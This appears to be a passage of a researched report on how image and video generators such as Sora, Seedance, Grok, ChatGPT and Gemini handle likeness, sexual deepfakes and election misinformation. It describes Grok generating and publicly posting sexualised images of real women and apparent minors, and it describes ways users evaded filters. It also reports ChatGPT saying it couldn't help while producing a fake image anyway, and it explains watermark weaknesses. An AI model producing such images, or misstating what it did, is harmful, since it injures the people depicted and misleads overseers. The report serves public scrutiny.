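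OpenAI compensated by checking what the videos showed. It applied stricter limits to uploads of people than to characters. Every such video carried a watermark when shared, and OpenAI could use search tools to trace a clip back to Sora. These measures limit how bad an unauthorised video can be and may help to identify its maker, but they don't establish that the person shown consented. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* notes that the company published no outside evaluation with the rules.

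There was little time to see how well the attestation worked. OpenAI described it on 23 March, announced the end of Sora the next day and closed the app a month later.

Sora may return under another company. In October, The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up that makes AI video tools for filmmakers. *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists the founders as Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, former Sora research head Bill Peebles and former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. The two sides had not agreed whether the start-up would get the model's weights. If it does, it will need its own consent system, because the characters and attestations belonged to OpenAI's product.

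### Actors and characters in Seedance 2.0

ByteDance had a similar dispute over its Seedance 2.0 video generator, which officially launched in China on 12 February 2026. Clips on Chinese social media had already shown cats fighting Godzilla and people playing basketball with LeBron James. Sixth Tone reports that ByteDance responded by blocking uploads of celebrity faces and requiring users to verify their identity before making videos of themselves. The identity check resembles Sora's character system in that both require the person shown to take part.

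The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance that day of releasing the model without meaningful safeguards against copyright infringement. On 13 February, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses. Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter the same day, accusing it of supplying Seedance with a "pirated library" of Disney's characters, according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*.

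ByteDance said on 15 February that it was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorised use of intellectual property and likeness. Euronews (2026) notes that the company did not explain how, although it had earlier told the BBC that it had paused uploads of pictures of real people.

Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported on 20 February that the Motion Picture Association (MPA) had sent the letter, in which it wrote that it wanted "far more than general statements". It was the MPA's first such letter to a major AI company. The MPA rejected the idea that users were to blame. According to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026), it argued that ByteDance had trained the model on studios' work without permission and released it without safeguards.

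If the MPA is right about the training, blocking uploads would solve only part of the problem, because a model that has learned a character or an actor's face can generate it from a text prompt. ByteDance would also need to check prompts and finished clips, or retrain the model.

When ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 internationally in late March through CapCut, its video editing app, it no longer let users make videos from pictures or videos containing real faces. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* also describes tests with an outside partner and technology to block unauthorised intellectual property. The Next Web (2026) called the new safeguards "substantive, at least on paper".

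OpenAI and ByteDance adopted opposite rules for uploads in the same month. In the example of the 100 birthday videos, OpenAI's rule could allow all 100, while ByteDance's would block them all, including the 70 with permission. ByteDance's rule is much easier to enforce because software only has to detect a real face, not identify whose it is.

Despite the dispute, Seedance 2.0 topped the Arena leaderboard in April. Arena voters have no way of knowing whether the people in a clip agreed to appear.

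On 17 August, ByteDance and the MPA signed an agreement that covers both Seedance and the Seedream image generators, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). Chen's *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood* (2026) describes it as a memorandum of understanding. Two days later, TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reported further safeguards. The agreement may settle the studios' complaint about films and characters, but not necessarily the actors' complaint, because the MPA represents studios and an actor's face is separate from the copyright in a film.

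### Artists' names and studio characters

Some of the controls for public figures also apply to artists and brands. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist and kept a list of artists' names to block. ChatGPT also replaced the names of branded objects with generic terms, much as it replaced "Kim Jong-un" with "a political leader". With 4o image generation, OpenAI relaxed its rule on public figures but still refused requests for the style of a living artist.

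A style is harder to detect than a face, because a finished picture may resemble the work of many artists. The check therefore depends heavily on the name in the prompt, and a user can avoid it by naming something else. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI blocked artists' names but allowed the styles of studios, and that users generated many pictures in the style of the animation studio Ghibli. ChatGPT sometimes refused requests for studio styles, apparently against OpenAI's intentions.

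Permission is easier to get for studio characters than for real people's faces, because one company can license many characters at once. According to Caixin Global, Disney agreed in December 2025 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let Sora use more than 200 of its characters for three years. A comparable deal for 200 actors would need each actor's consent, and each might set different conditions.

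### Free expression and prior consent

Jang favors permissive rules in general. She argues that employees of AI companies should not decide what people may create, and that companies notice possible harms more easily than the jokes, ideas and inventions that a ban prevents. OpenAI cites education, history, satire and political speech as reasons for permissive rules on depicting public figures.

Satire is probably the strongest example, because politicians have little reason to approve pictures that mock them. A rule of prior consent would therefore leave mostly flattering pictures of powerful people. OpenAI's opt-out has a weaker form of the same problem, because politicians who dislike the jokes can opt out.

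The libertarian magazine Reason warns that giving rights holders too much control over AI could restrict the public's freedom of expression. It also points out that laws on the use of a person's likeness have traditionally covered commercial uses, while newer bills would go further.

SAG-AFTRA and the talent agencies argue for consent on behalf of people who make their living from their faces and voices. Bernice King disputes the appeal to free speech, writing that many of the videos of her father "never rose to the level of free speech". Zelda Williams found videos of her father distressing and said he would not have wanted them; her complaint was not about money or deception. BGR argued that OpenAI's 2025 policy made deepfakes too easy.

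Much of the disagreement is about who should bear the harm when a company wrongly blocks or allows a request. Someone whose satirical request is blocked can still write the joke or draw it by hand, but a person shown in a realistic video without consent can't recall the copies. This favours requiring prior consent for realistic video, especially of private people, and allowing more freedom for obvious caricatures of politicians.

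OpenAI's rules are generally stricter for video than for images. It allowed images of adult public figures in March 2025, but six months later it blocked videos of living ones. Images are also becoming more realistic, though, and OpenAI warns that the greater realism of Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people than Images 2.0 did.

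## What happened when a generator was made more permissive about sexual content?

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has an image generator that allows more sexual content than its main rivals do. Around New Year 2026, people used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly on the social network X.

People can use Grok through a private chat inside X, through a separate app and website, or through @Grok, an X account that replies in public to anyone who mentions it. xAI restricted these at different times and to different degrees.

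### From "Spicy" mode to the Edit Image button

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the fullest dated history of Grok's image models. Grok first made pictures in August 2024, using another company's model. xAI switched to its own model, Aurora, that December. @Grok began generating pictures in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. In July 2025, xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face the same in an edited picture. That is useful for retouching a family photo, but it also makes the person in a sexual deepfake more recognisable.

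The "Spicy" mode followed in August 2025. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* quotes a deleted post by an xAI employee, who wrote that the mode "can do nudity". Early users found nude videos slightly tricky to make, but some succeeded. Grok Imagine also generally allowed pictures of real people, though it refused to show Donald Trump pregnant.

On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. The companies began investigating sexual images on 28 December. That day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16.

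Three days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that interest in Grok's editing then rose sharply. @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Many users asked it to remove the clothes of women and children in real photographs or to put them in bikinis.

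### How many of the pictures were sexual

Researchers made four estimates of the share of pictures that were sexual. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They also report an estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made from a random sample. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics published its own count and updated it in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis of 24 hours of @Grok's pictures by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

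| Analysis | Pictures examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1–7 January | Sexualised women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December–8 January | Sexualised men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | About 20,000, from 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | About half |
| Oh | One day's output in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing | 85% |

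The shares differ partly because they use different definitions and dates. Applying the first to the total gives 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women, and applying the second gives just over 3 million of anyone. Some later accounts wrongly call the 3 million "explicit". The Center counted people in swimwear, so its figure includes pictures that many policies would allow, and it didn't establish who had consented. But even by the lowest estimate, a single account produced a very large number of sexualised pictures.

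The figure for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty.

None of these analyses covers what people made privately in the app or on the website.

### The January restrictions

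X and xAI limited @Grok's image features to paying subscribers on 8 January, and Grok announced the change the next day. The number of images fell significantly. A spokesperson for Britain's prime minister objected that the change turned unlawful images into "a premium service". xAI argued that the restriction would deter anonymous abuse, but the commentator Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

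In a broader change on 14 January, X announced that @Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes a second measure, which blocked @Grok and the chat inside X from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The announcement, as quoted, didn't mention Grok's separate app or website.

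xAI later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had blocked prompts for sexualised deepfakes on @Grok from 8 January, and in the X chat and the separate app and website from 14 January. Outside tests found something different.

### Whether the restrictions held

The restrictions on X reduced the share of @Grok's pictures that showed people in minimal attire. AI Forensics found that it fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January, though some of that drop may have come from the loss of free users, who perhaps made different requests. Grok could still produce full nudity and sexual acts on the app and website. As late as 19 January, the group was finding Grok Imagine pictures of people who appeared to be minors.

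Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, ran tests for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) using accounts representing teenagers aged 13 to 17. It tested the app, the website and @Grok, with free and paid plans. The testers avoided sophisticated ways of tricking the system because most teenagers wouldn't have access to them. On 15 January, it was still "relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes with a free account. The website didn't ask for a user's age, and the app accepted whatever age the user gave. Even with Kids Mode on, the image generator made sexualised pictures.

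Common Sense Media did not publish the number of attempts or the share that succeeded, so its test shows that the safeguards failed but not how often. A test by a reporter from The Verge, who tried Grok on photos of himself, has the same limitation. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok removed his clothes for free in the app, in the X chat and on the website. This shows a large gap in the rule against undressing real people, though a test on one man can't show how Grok treated women. Conger and colleagues found a smaller gap, reporting that @Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

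The company that runs X said that by March its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The Privacy Commissioner of Canada objected that the original total was unknown. xAI gave no figures for the app and website.

In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok creations and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos made without the subject's consent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that these included photorealistic pictures of celebrities and videos of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some had appeared on X only days earlier. Grok hides the dates on its links, so some of the others may have predated the newer filters. xAI and X didn't answer questions about the material, but it soon disappeared from both sites.

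Researchers who spoke to WIRED thought the filters had reduced images undressing real people, and fewer were appearing on X. Users on deepfake forums complained about the tighter moderation, which is indirect evidence that it was working. But they also got around the filters by describing sexual scenes without explicit words.

These findings are compatible, because a filter can stop most requests to undress a woman in an uploaded photograph and still miss an indirectly worded request for a sexual video of a film star. Readers also can't tell from public links how often either kind of request succeeds. To measure that, a tester would have to send the same prompts to all of Grok's versions before and after each change, as OpenAI does when comparing its models.

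### What caused the failure

xAI and X blamed "adversarial users" who got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". That may explain some of the pictures. But people also succeeded with "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes", which no filter against undressing should miss.

The decision to allow sexual content played a less direct role than it first appears. Many of the January pictures showed bikinis and underwear rather than nudity, so a ban on nudity alone wouldn't have stopped them. xAI already had a rule against depicting a person's likeness "in a pornographic manner", but that doesn't clearly cover a picture of someone in a bikini. xAI lacked an enforced rule against sexualising real people in uploaded photographs, which a company could need whether or not it allows nude pictures of fictional adults.

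The permissive approach probably still weakened enforcement. In a lawsuit against Musk's companies, Virginia cites Grok's published system prompt, the model's standing instructions. According to the state, these told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that "teenage" or "girl" doesn't necessarily mean underage. Such instructions would reduce false refusals, such as refusing a request for a birthday card for a teenage girl. They would also make refusals less likely in an editor that can change the clothes of anyone on X.

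The editing feature made the abuse possible, but it had existed on @Grok since about April 2025. Common Sense Media cites reporting that people were using it to undress women by June or July. The new button is a weaker explanation for the sudden increase than its timing suggests, because it sent users to Grok's website, while the millions of pictures counted came from @Grok. The steepest rise followed Musk's bikini picture, which showed a huge audience what the tool could do.

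Public replies then spread the idea further, because each result appeared under the original post, where the person in the photo could see it and other users could copy the request. In Oh's analysis, @Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, while the five other leading deepfake websites averaged 79. X also gained from the traffic, at least in the short term. On 6 January, its head of product wrote that the previous days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but did not mention the images.

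The evidence for weak filters and poor preparation is stronger. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it already filtered prompts and outputs, partly by looking for keywords such as "child", and checked for known abuse images. Keyword filters work poorly when the photograph, rather than the prompt, shows that the person is a child. In its privacy assessment, xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk and had not considered that many users might try it at once. It did not assess @Grok separately because it saw the account as just another way to use existing features. The commissioner disagreed, since everyone who can read a thread can see the pictures @Grok posts there.

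A small safety team may have contributed. Grok's had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The companies also responded slowly, taking more than ten days from the start of their investigation to introduce their first technical restrictions. @Grok posted nearly all of the 4.4 million images in that time.

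Preference training is the only candidate explanation with no public evidence for or against it. The commissioner's history gives the dates of Grok's image models and describes the improvement in facial likeness, but not how xAI tuned the models or what any reward measured. A preference reward could have made the outputs more revealing, as PickScore did in experiments on open generators. But xAI has not published the comparison needed to find out, and the January pictures don't require that explanation, because users asked for the revealing clothes.

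The share of revealing pictures on X fell sharply within two weeks, after xAI changed who could use the generator and what its filters blocked. During the same period, people using the app and website could still get far more explicit pictures. If X, the app and the website all ran the same model, as the commissioner's account suggests, the difference came mainly from the checks around it.

### The rules on adult sexual content

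The four companies' rules differ most on fictional adults. Google Cloud bars customers from making sexually explicit pictures, whether or not the person is real. Midjourney has long told users in its community guidelines to avoid nudity and sexual imagery. OpenAI restricts erotic pictures and relies heavily on filters, which blocked 89% of the hostile sexual prompts in its test of Images 2.5. xAI, by contrast, warns in its terms that Grok may produce "sexual situations", and Musk has said that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in R-rated films.

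The written rules are more alike for real people. Google bans non-consensual intimate imagery, and xAI bans pornographic depictions of a person's likeness and any sexualisation of children. In April, X also said it prohibits using its tools to undress real people. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted, however, that xAI's terms don't seem to forbid a sexual deepfake made with the subject's consent, although the company has no way to check for it.

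The products do not always follow the rules. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked prompts like those behind the Grok deepfakes when WIRED tried them. Google's Gemini refused one prompt but responded to another by drawing a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

There is a reasonable case for xAI's position on fictional adults. A nude picture of someone who doesn't exist violates nobody's privacy, and adults can already see nudity in films and museums. A blanket ban also hinders people who want nothing pornographic, such as life-drawing teachers and lingerie sellers. Musk's comparison to films is useful because film ratings restrict who may watch a scene without forbidding it.

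The comparison with R-rated films is flawed because a film studio knows that its actors are adults and has their consent, while a generator has to infer from a prompt or picture whether a person is real and how old they look. An R rating also depends on someone checking the viewer's age, which Grok's website didn't do when Common Sense Media tested it.

A blanket ban on nudity also provides a second layer of protection when an age check fails. Suppose a permissive service makes a million nude pictures a day, and one in 1,000 appears to show a child. An age classifier that catches 97% of those, as OpenAI's did with uploaded photographs, would miss 30 a day. If the service also blocked nudity, and its nudity filter independently missed 4% of those 30, about one a day would get through. The example is hypothetical, and the two filters would probably share some blind spots, but it shows why a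 company that allows fictional nudity needs better age and likeness detection than one that doesn't.

One compromise would allow nudity only in pictures made from text and block it whenever an upload contains a real face. This would protect private people fairly well, but celebrities would still need separate checks. SpaceX told investors in May that Grok's more permissive modes carry "heightened risks", including non-consensual imagery. It also set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok, according to IBTimes UK.

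### Regulators and the question of responsibility

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day, both temporarily. Other governments began investigations that have taken much longer.

Canada's privacy commissioner was the first to produce detailed findings, on 11 June. X and xAI had argued that users were primarily responsible for what they generated, and that users, not the companies, were using the personal information in the photographs. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built, hosted and profited from the tool. Canadian privacy law therefore required them to get express consent from the people shown, and they had no process for doing so. The commissioner accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a service like X, but concluded that the companies then had to prevent the images by other means.

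The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could prove that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but agreed to other recommendations, including annual outside audits with statistics on the safeguards' effectiveness. Those statistics would fill the largest gap in the evidence if the companies or the commissioner published them. The commissioner can't compel compliance or impose a penalty, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026).

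Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January, but decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts see some age-restricted pornography. It had not yet made any findings about Grok.

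The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was also unresolved in early December. The act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

The EU also passed a new law, and since 2 December 2026 its AI Act has banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers products designed for this purpose and those sold without reasonable measures to prevent it (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). The second category matters more for a general generator like Grok, which xAI says it never intended for deepfakes. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had yet to enforce the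 existing ones. But the new law applies to the generator itself, while the Digital Services Act applies to platforms, which a private picture made in an app may never reach.

### The Take It Down Act and the American lawsuits

The main US federal law on this subject is the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

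The law covers only part of the Grok case. It targets publication, so it can apply to a nude deepfake posted on X but not to one that a user makes in the app and keeps. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, which would exclude many of the bikini pictures. The removal duty starts only after the victim has found the picture, and it was not yet in force during the New Year wave.

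Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection law on 23 November. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* that Virginia accuses the companies of removing standard safeguards to attract users and of misleading the public about the January restrictions. The state argues that the subscriber limit simply made the abuse profitable. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, plus any profits from the alleged violations. SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that those people should be prosecuted.

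US law generally shields websites from liability for what their users post, but it is unclear whether that protection applies when the site's own AI makes the picture. Suing over the companies' own statements may help the states avoid this question. St. Clair sued xAI in January over deepfakes of her, and a federal class action in California followed in March, alleging that the manipulated images included apparent minors.

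xAI has also gone to court against a user. In July, it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as the company's first such case and points out that other plaintiffs are arguing the opposite, that xAI is responsible for what Grok makes.

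## How do companies handle realistic but misleading images?

The same photorealistic picture of police raiding a voter registration drive could be used as a still in a television drama or as a lie about an election. The caption and where the picture is posted make it deceptive, but a filter that inspects the prompt and the finished picture usually has no access to either.

Preference training adds to the problem because people comparing pictures often choose the more convincing one. OpenAI warned in its cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 that greater realism can make deepfakes of real people, places and events more convincing. As realism improves, each deceptive picture that gets past the filters can do more damage, even if the filters still catch the same share.

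In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, says that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of election misinformation, some of it related to AI.

### Rules that depend on intent

Google's general AI policy bans misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices when a user makes them "in order to deceive". That wording leaves room for satire, fiction and teaching materials. It also makes the rule hard to enforce during generation, because the image doesn't show what the user plans to do with it.

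A company can look for signs that a realistic image may mislead, such as a broadcaster's logo, a government letterhead or a ballot box. OpenAI checks uploads and instructions together, which should also help, for example when a customer uploads a real photo of a polling station and asks the generator to add six police officers.

Brennan Center testers got around one company's safeguard by using another company's product. They asked Runway, an image and video generator, to show someone tampering with mail ballots, and Runway drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. They then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to add the ballots, which it did, according to Ahmed (2026) in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Runway's substitution had left a fake that needed only one small edit. Ahmed argues that an outright refusal may sometimes be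 better.

### Tests with false news

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro within two weeks of its release in November 2025. It chose 30 false claims that had recently spread online, with five each on health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, global brands and Russian influence operations, and turned each claim into a short prompt (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025, *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*).

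Nano Banana Pro made a convincing picture for all 30 false claims that NewsGuard tested, each on the first attempt. The pictures included a Russian passport for Ukraine's president and a CNN report that vaccines cause autism. Given this result, the true success rate for similar claims is probably at least 90%. But NewsGuard picked claims that a picture could plausibly support, so the result doesn't apply to every kind of falsehood.

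For three of the claims, the generator added believable details that the prompt hadn't mentioned. One prompt asked for an MSNBC broadcast, and the picture showed a real presenter from the channel. Another asked for a social media post by the head of a restaurant chain, and the generator supplied the executive's name. Filling in a vague prompt makes ordinary pictures better, but here it made the hoaxes more persuasive.

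In an August 2024 test by NewsGuard, Grok illustrated 16 of 20 false news claims, Midjourney nine and OpenAI's DALL-E two. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that by October 2026, OpenAI's new generator was making false images of midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The claims were different, so OpenAI's two results don't measure a trend. OpenAI has also loosened its rules on public figures since DALL·E 3, which may explain part of the gap.

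In OpenAI's own test of Images 2.5, fewer than 1% of political prompts led to an unsafe picture, far below NewsGuard's 80%, but the two tests count different things. NewsGuard counts pictures that advance a false claim, while OpenAI counts pictures that break its policy. A realistic picture of a candidate in an invented situation could therefore fail NewsGuard's test and still be allowed under OpenAI's policy. The tests also used different prompts and possibly different versions of the model.

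### The same prompts, six months apart

The Brennan Center tested six image generators in spring 2026 and again in October. In the spring, all six produced fake election material, including images of a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that the retest found real safety improvements at only one company, OpenAI. The table shows the three products that changed most, using details from Ahmed and from EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

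| Product | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes | Answered election fraud prompts with cartoons |
| Gemini | Put a visible mark on its pictures | Made more realistic pictures with no visible mark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |

By using cartoons, OpenAI deliberately gives up the realism that preference training usually rewards. A cartoon of ballot fraud still illustrates a false claim, but few people would mistake it for evidence. This approach disadvantages customers with a good reason to want a photorealistic scene, such as a teacher preparing a lesson on spotting fakes.

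ChatGPT had also become more consistent between modes. In the spring, its slower mode would make a Homeland Security memo only with a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" mark and refused to remove the mark, while the fast mode removed it on request. By October, the fast mode drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower mode refused to make one.

The improvement may not extend far beyond voting scenes. NewsGuard reported its 80% rate for fake pictures of candidates less than a week after the Brennan Center published its retest. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's new generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers that carried false claims about European leaders.

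### Imitating a news broadcaster

Protection can also depend on the country. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* describes a test by the German newsroom CORRECTIV, which asked four chatbots for realistic news posts, each containing one of eight false claims. ChatGPT made most of them immediately and the rest after simple workarounds. In one run, it wrote that it couldn't help but produced the image anyway. A refusal in text therefore doesn't prove that the system blocked the image, and a tester who checks only the text would wrongly score that run as safe.

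With ChatGPT, the testers could imitate Tagesschau, Germany's main television news programme, but not the BBC or the New York Times. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, which may come from a list of protected brands that covers English-language outlets better than German ones. Gemini also imitated the BBC and the New York Times, though less convincingly. Meta AI made only one picture, which left out the false claim. CORRECTIV cautions that other prompts or outlets could give different results.

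The rules for showing real politicians in news-like scenes vary just as much. In 2025, the Tow Center, a journalism research group, asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Grok allowed anything, 4o image generation allowed about half the figures, and Sora was highly restrictive.

### Fakes in circulation

In late July 2026, a fake Tagesschau report spread on TikTok, X, Instagram and Facebook. It claimed a Russian link to an attack on Berlin's Christopher Street Day parade. Notebookcheck reported that someone had made it up, apparently with ChatGPT. Another fake Tagesschau item, about a threat by Israel's prime minister, had appeared two weeks earlier.

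Video is harder to dismiss. GADMO, a German-Austrian fact-checking network, describes clips that social media users passed off as phone footage from the front in Ukraine, including scenes of crying soldiers. Most appeared to come from Sora 2. An expert at NewsGuard told the network that short clips demand less attention than, for example, a fake three-minute news report. Sora's restrictions on public figures did not cover invented soldiers. OpenAI embedded C2PA metadata in every Sora video, but the clips circulated as real footage anyway.

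### How metadata works

C2PA is a standard for recording a file's origin. When ChatGPT makes a picture, OpenAI's software adds a record to the file with details such as the tool and the date. The software also computes a short fingerprint of the picture, called a hash, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature using a public certificate, and the check fails if someone invented the record. If someone changes a pixel, the hash no longer matches.

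The method's weakness is that the record is separate from the pixels, so a screenshot copies the image but not the record. Uploading, resizing or converting a file can also remove or break the record, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

### How invisible watermarks work

An invisible watermark is a change to an image's pixels that is too small for people to notice. In a simple version, software makes each pixel one brightness level lighter or darker, following a secret random pattern of +1s and −1s. To find the mark, a detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies each result by the matching number in the pattern, and adds up the products.

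In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative results mostly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels, the total for a million pixels is usually within about 50,000 of zero (50 × √1,000,000). In a marked picture, every pixel contributes an extra 1, so the total rises by a million.

| Picture | Added by the watermark | Typical chance total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 20 |
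| Cropped to a quarter | 250,000 | 25,000 | 10 |
| Full picture after compression that removes 90% of the pattern | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2 |

Cropping leaves enough of the pattern to detect if the detector can align it with the remaining image. Heavy compression makes detection harder than cropping does. A detector that accepted a ratio of 2 would also flag about 2% of unmarked pictures.

Google's SynthID is more sophisticated than this, but it has similar limits. OpenAI says compression, cropping, noise, edits and format conversion can degrade a watermark. A watermark also holds less information than metadata, so it may show which company's tools made a picture but not when or how.

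### Why OpenAI chose SynthID

OpenAI adopted the SynthID watermark in May 2026, four months before Images 2.5, and now combines it with C2PA metadata. OpenAI says it uses both because metadata gives more detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

Durability can't be the only reason OpenAI introduced SynthID, because Images 2.0 already had an invisible watermark in April, which OpenAI checked with internal tools. OpenAI introduced SynthID together with a public verification page and described it as working across platforms. A shared watermark is probably more useful to a newspaper or social network, which would otherwise need a separate detector for every company.

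For now, the public page detects only OpenAI's signals, in images, audio files and PDFs. Suppose a journalist checks 100 fake pictures. OpenAI's tools made 40 of them, and 30 of those still carry a signal. The page identifies those 30 and finds nothing in the other 70. It also finds nothing in a genuine photograph, so OpenAI draws no conclusion when the page finds no signal.

A positive result links an image to OpenAI's tools but doesn't establish that the scene is false, since someone might have used ChatGPT only to brighten a real photograph. An old photograph with a misleading new caption can also deceive people without any use of AI.

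### The cost of a visible mark

People can see a visible mark without special software, but it spoils the picture. A shop can't easily use a product photo with "AI-generated" in the corner, and a filmmaker can't cut a watermarked clip into a scene. A mark near the edge is also easy to crop out, as NewsGuard found with Nano Banana Pro's.

Sora used a moving watermark with the creator's name, which is harder to crop out than a fixed one but more distracting. According to OpenAI, many Sora videos carried the moving watermark.

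ChatGPT adds a visible mark only if the customer asks for one. That helps honest customers label their work, but somebody planning a hoax won't ask. Copilot put a small "AI-Generated" label on every fake in CORRECTIV's test. When Google launched Nano Banana Pro, it kept its visible mark for free users and removed it for subscribers to Ultra, its most expensive plan. By the Brennan Center's October test, Gemini's pictures had no visible mark, although the invisible watermark remained.

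Companies have a reason to prefer invisible marks, which barely change how a customer's image looks. But viewers have to upload an image to a verification page to detect the mark, and a person scrolling through a feed won't do that for each picture.

### What the marking laws require

The EU's transparency rules for AI content have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Notebookcheck. Article 50 of the AI Act requires generator providers to mark outputs in a machine-readable way. Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. This duty is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work. An invisible mark can satisfy the provider's duty, so the lack of visible labels in CORRECTIV's test doesn't by itself prove a violation.

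The disclosure duty does not cover people acting privately, but other laws may. The German media lawyer Christian Solmecke classifies convincing fake news posts as forged electronic documents, which can make creating and spreading them a crime.

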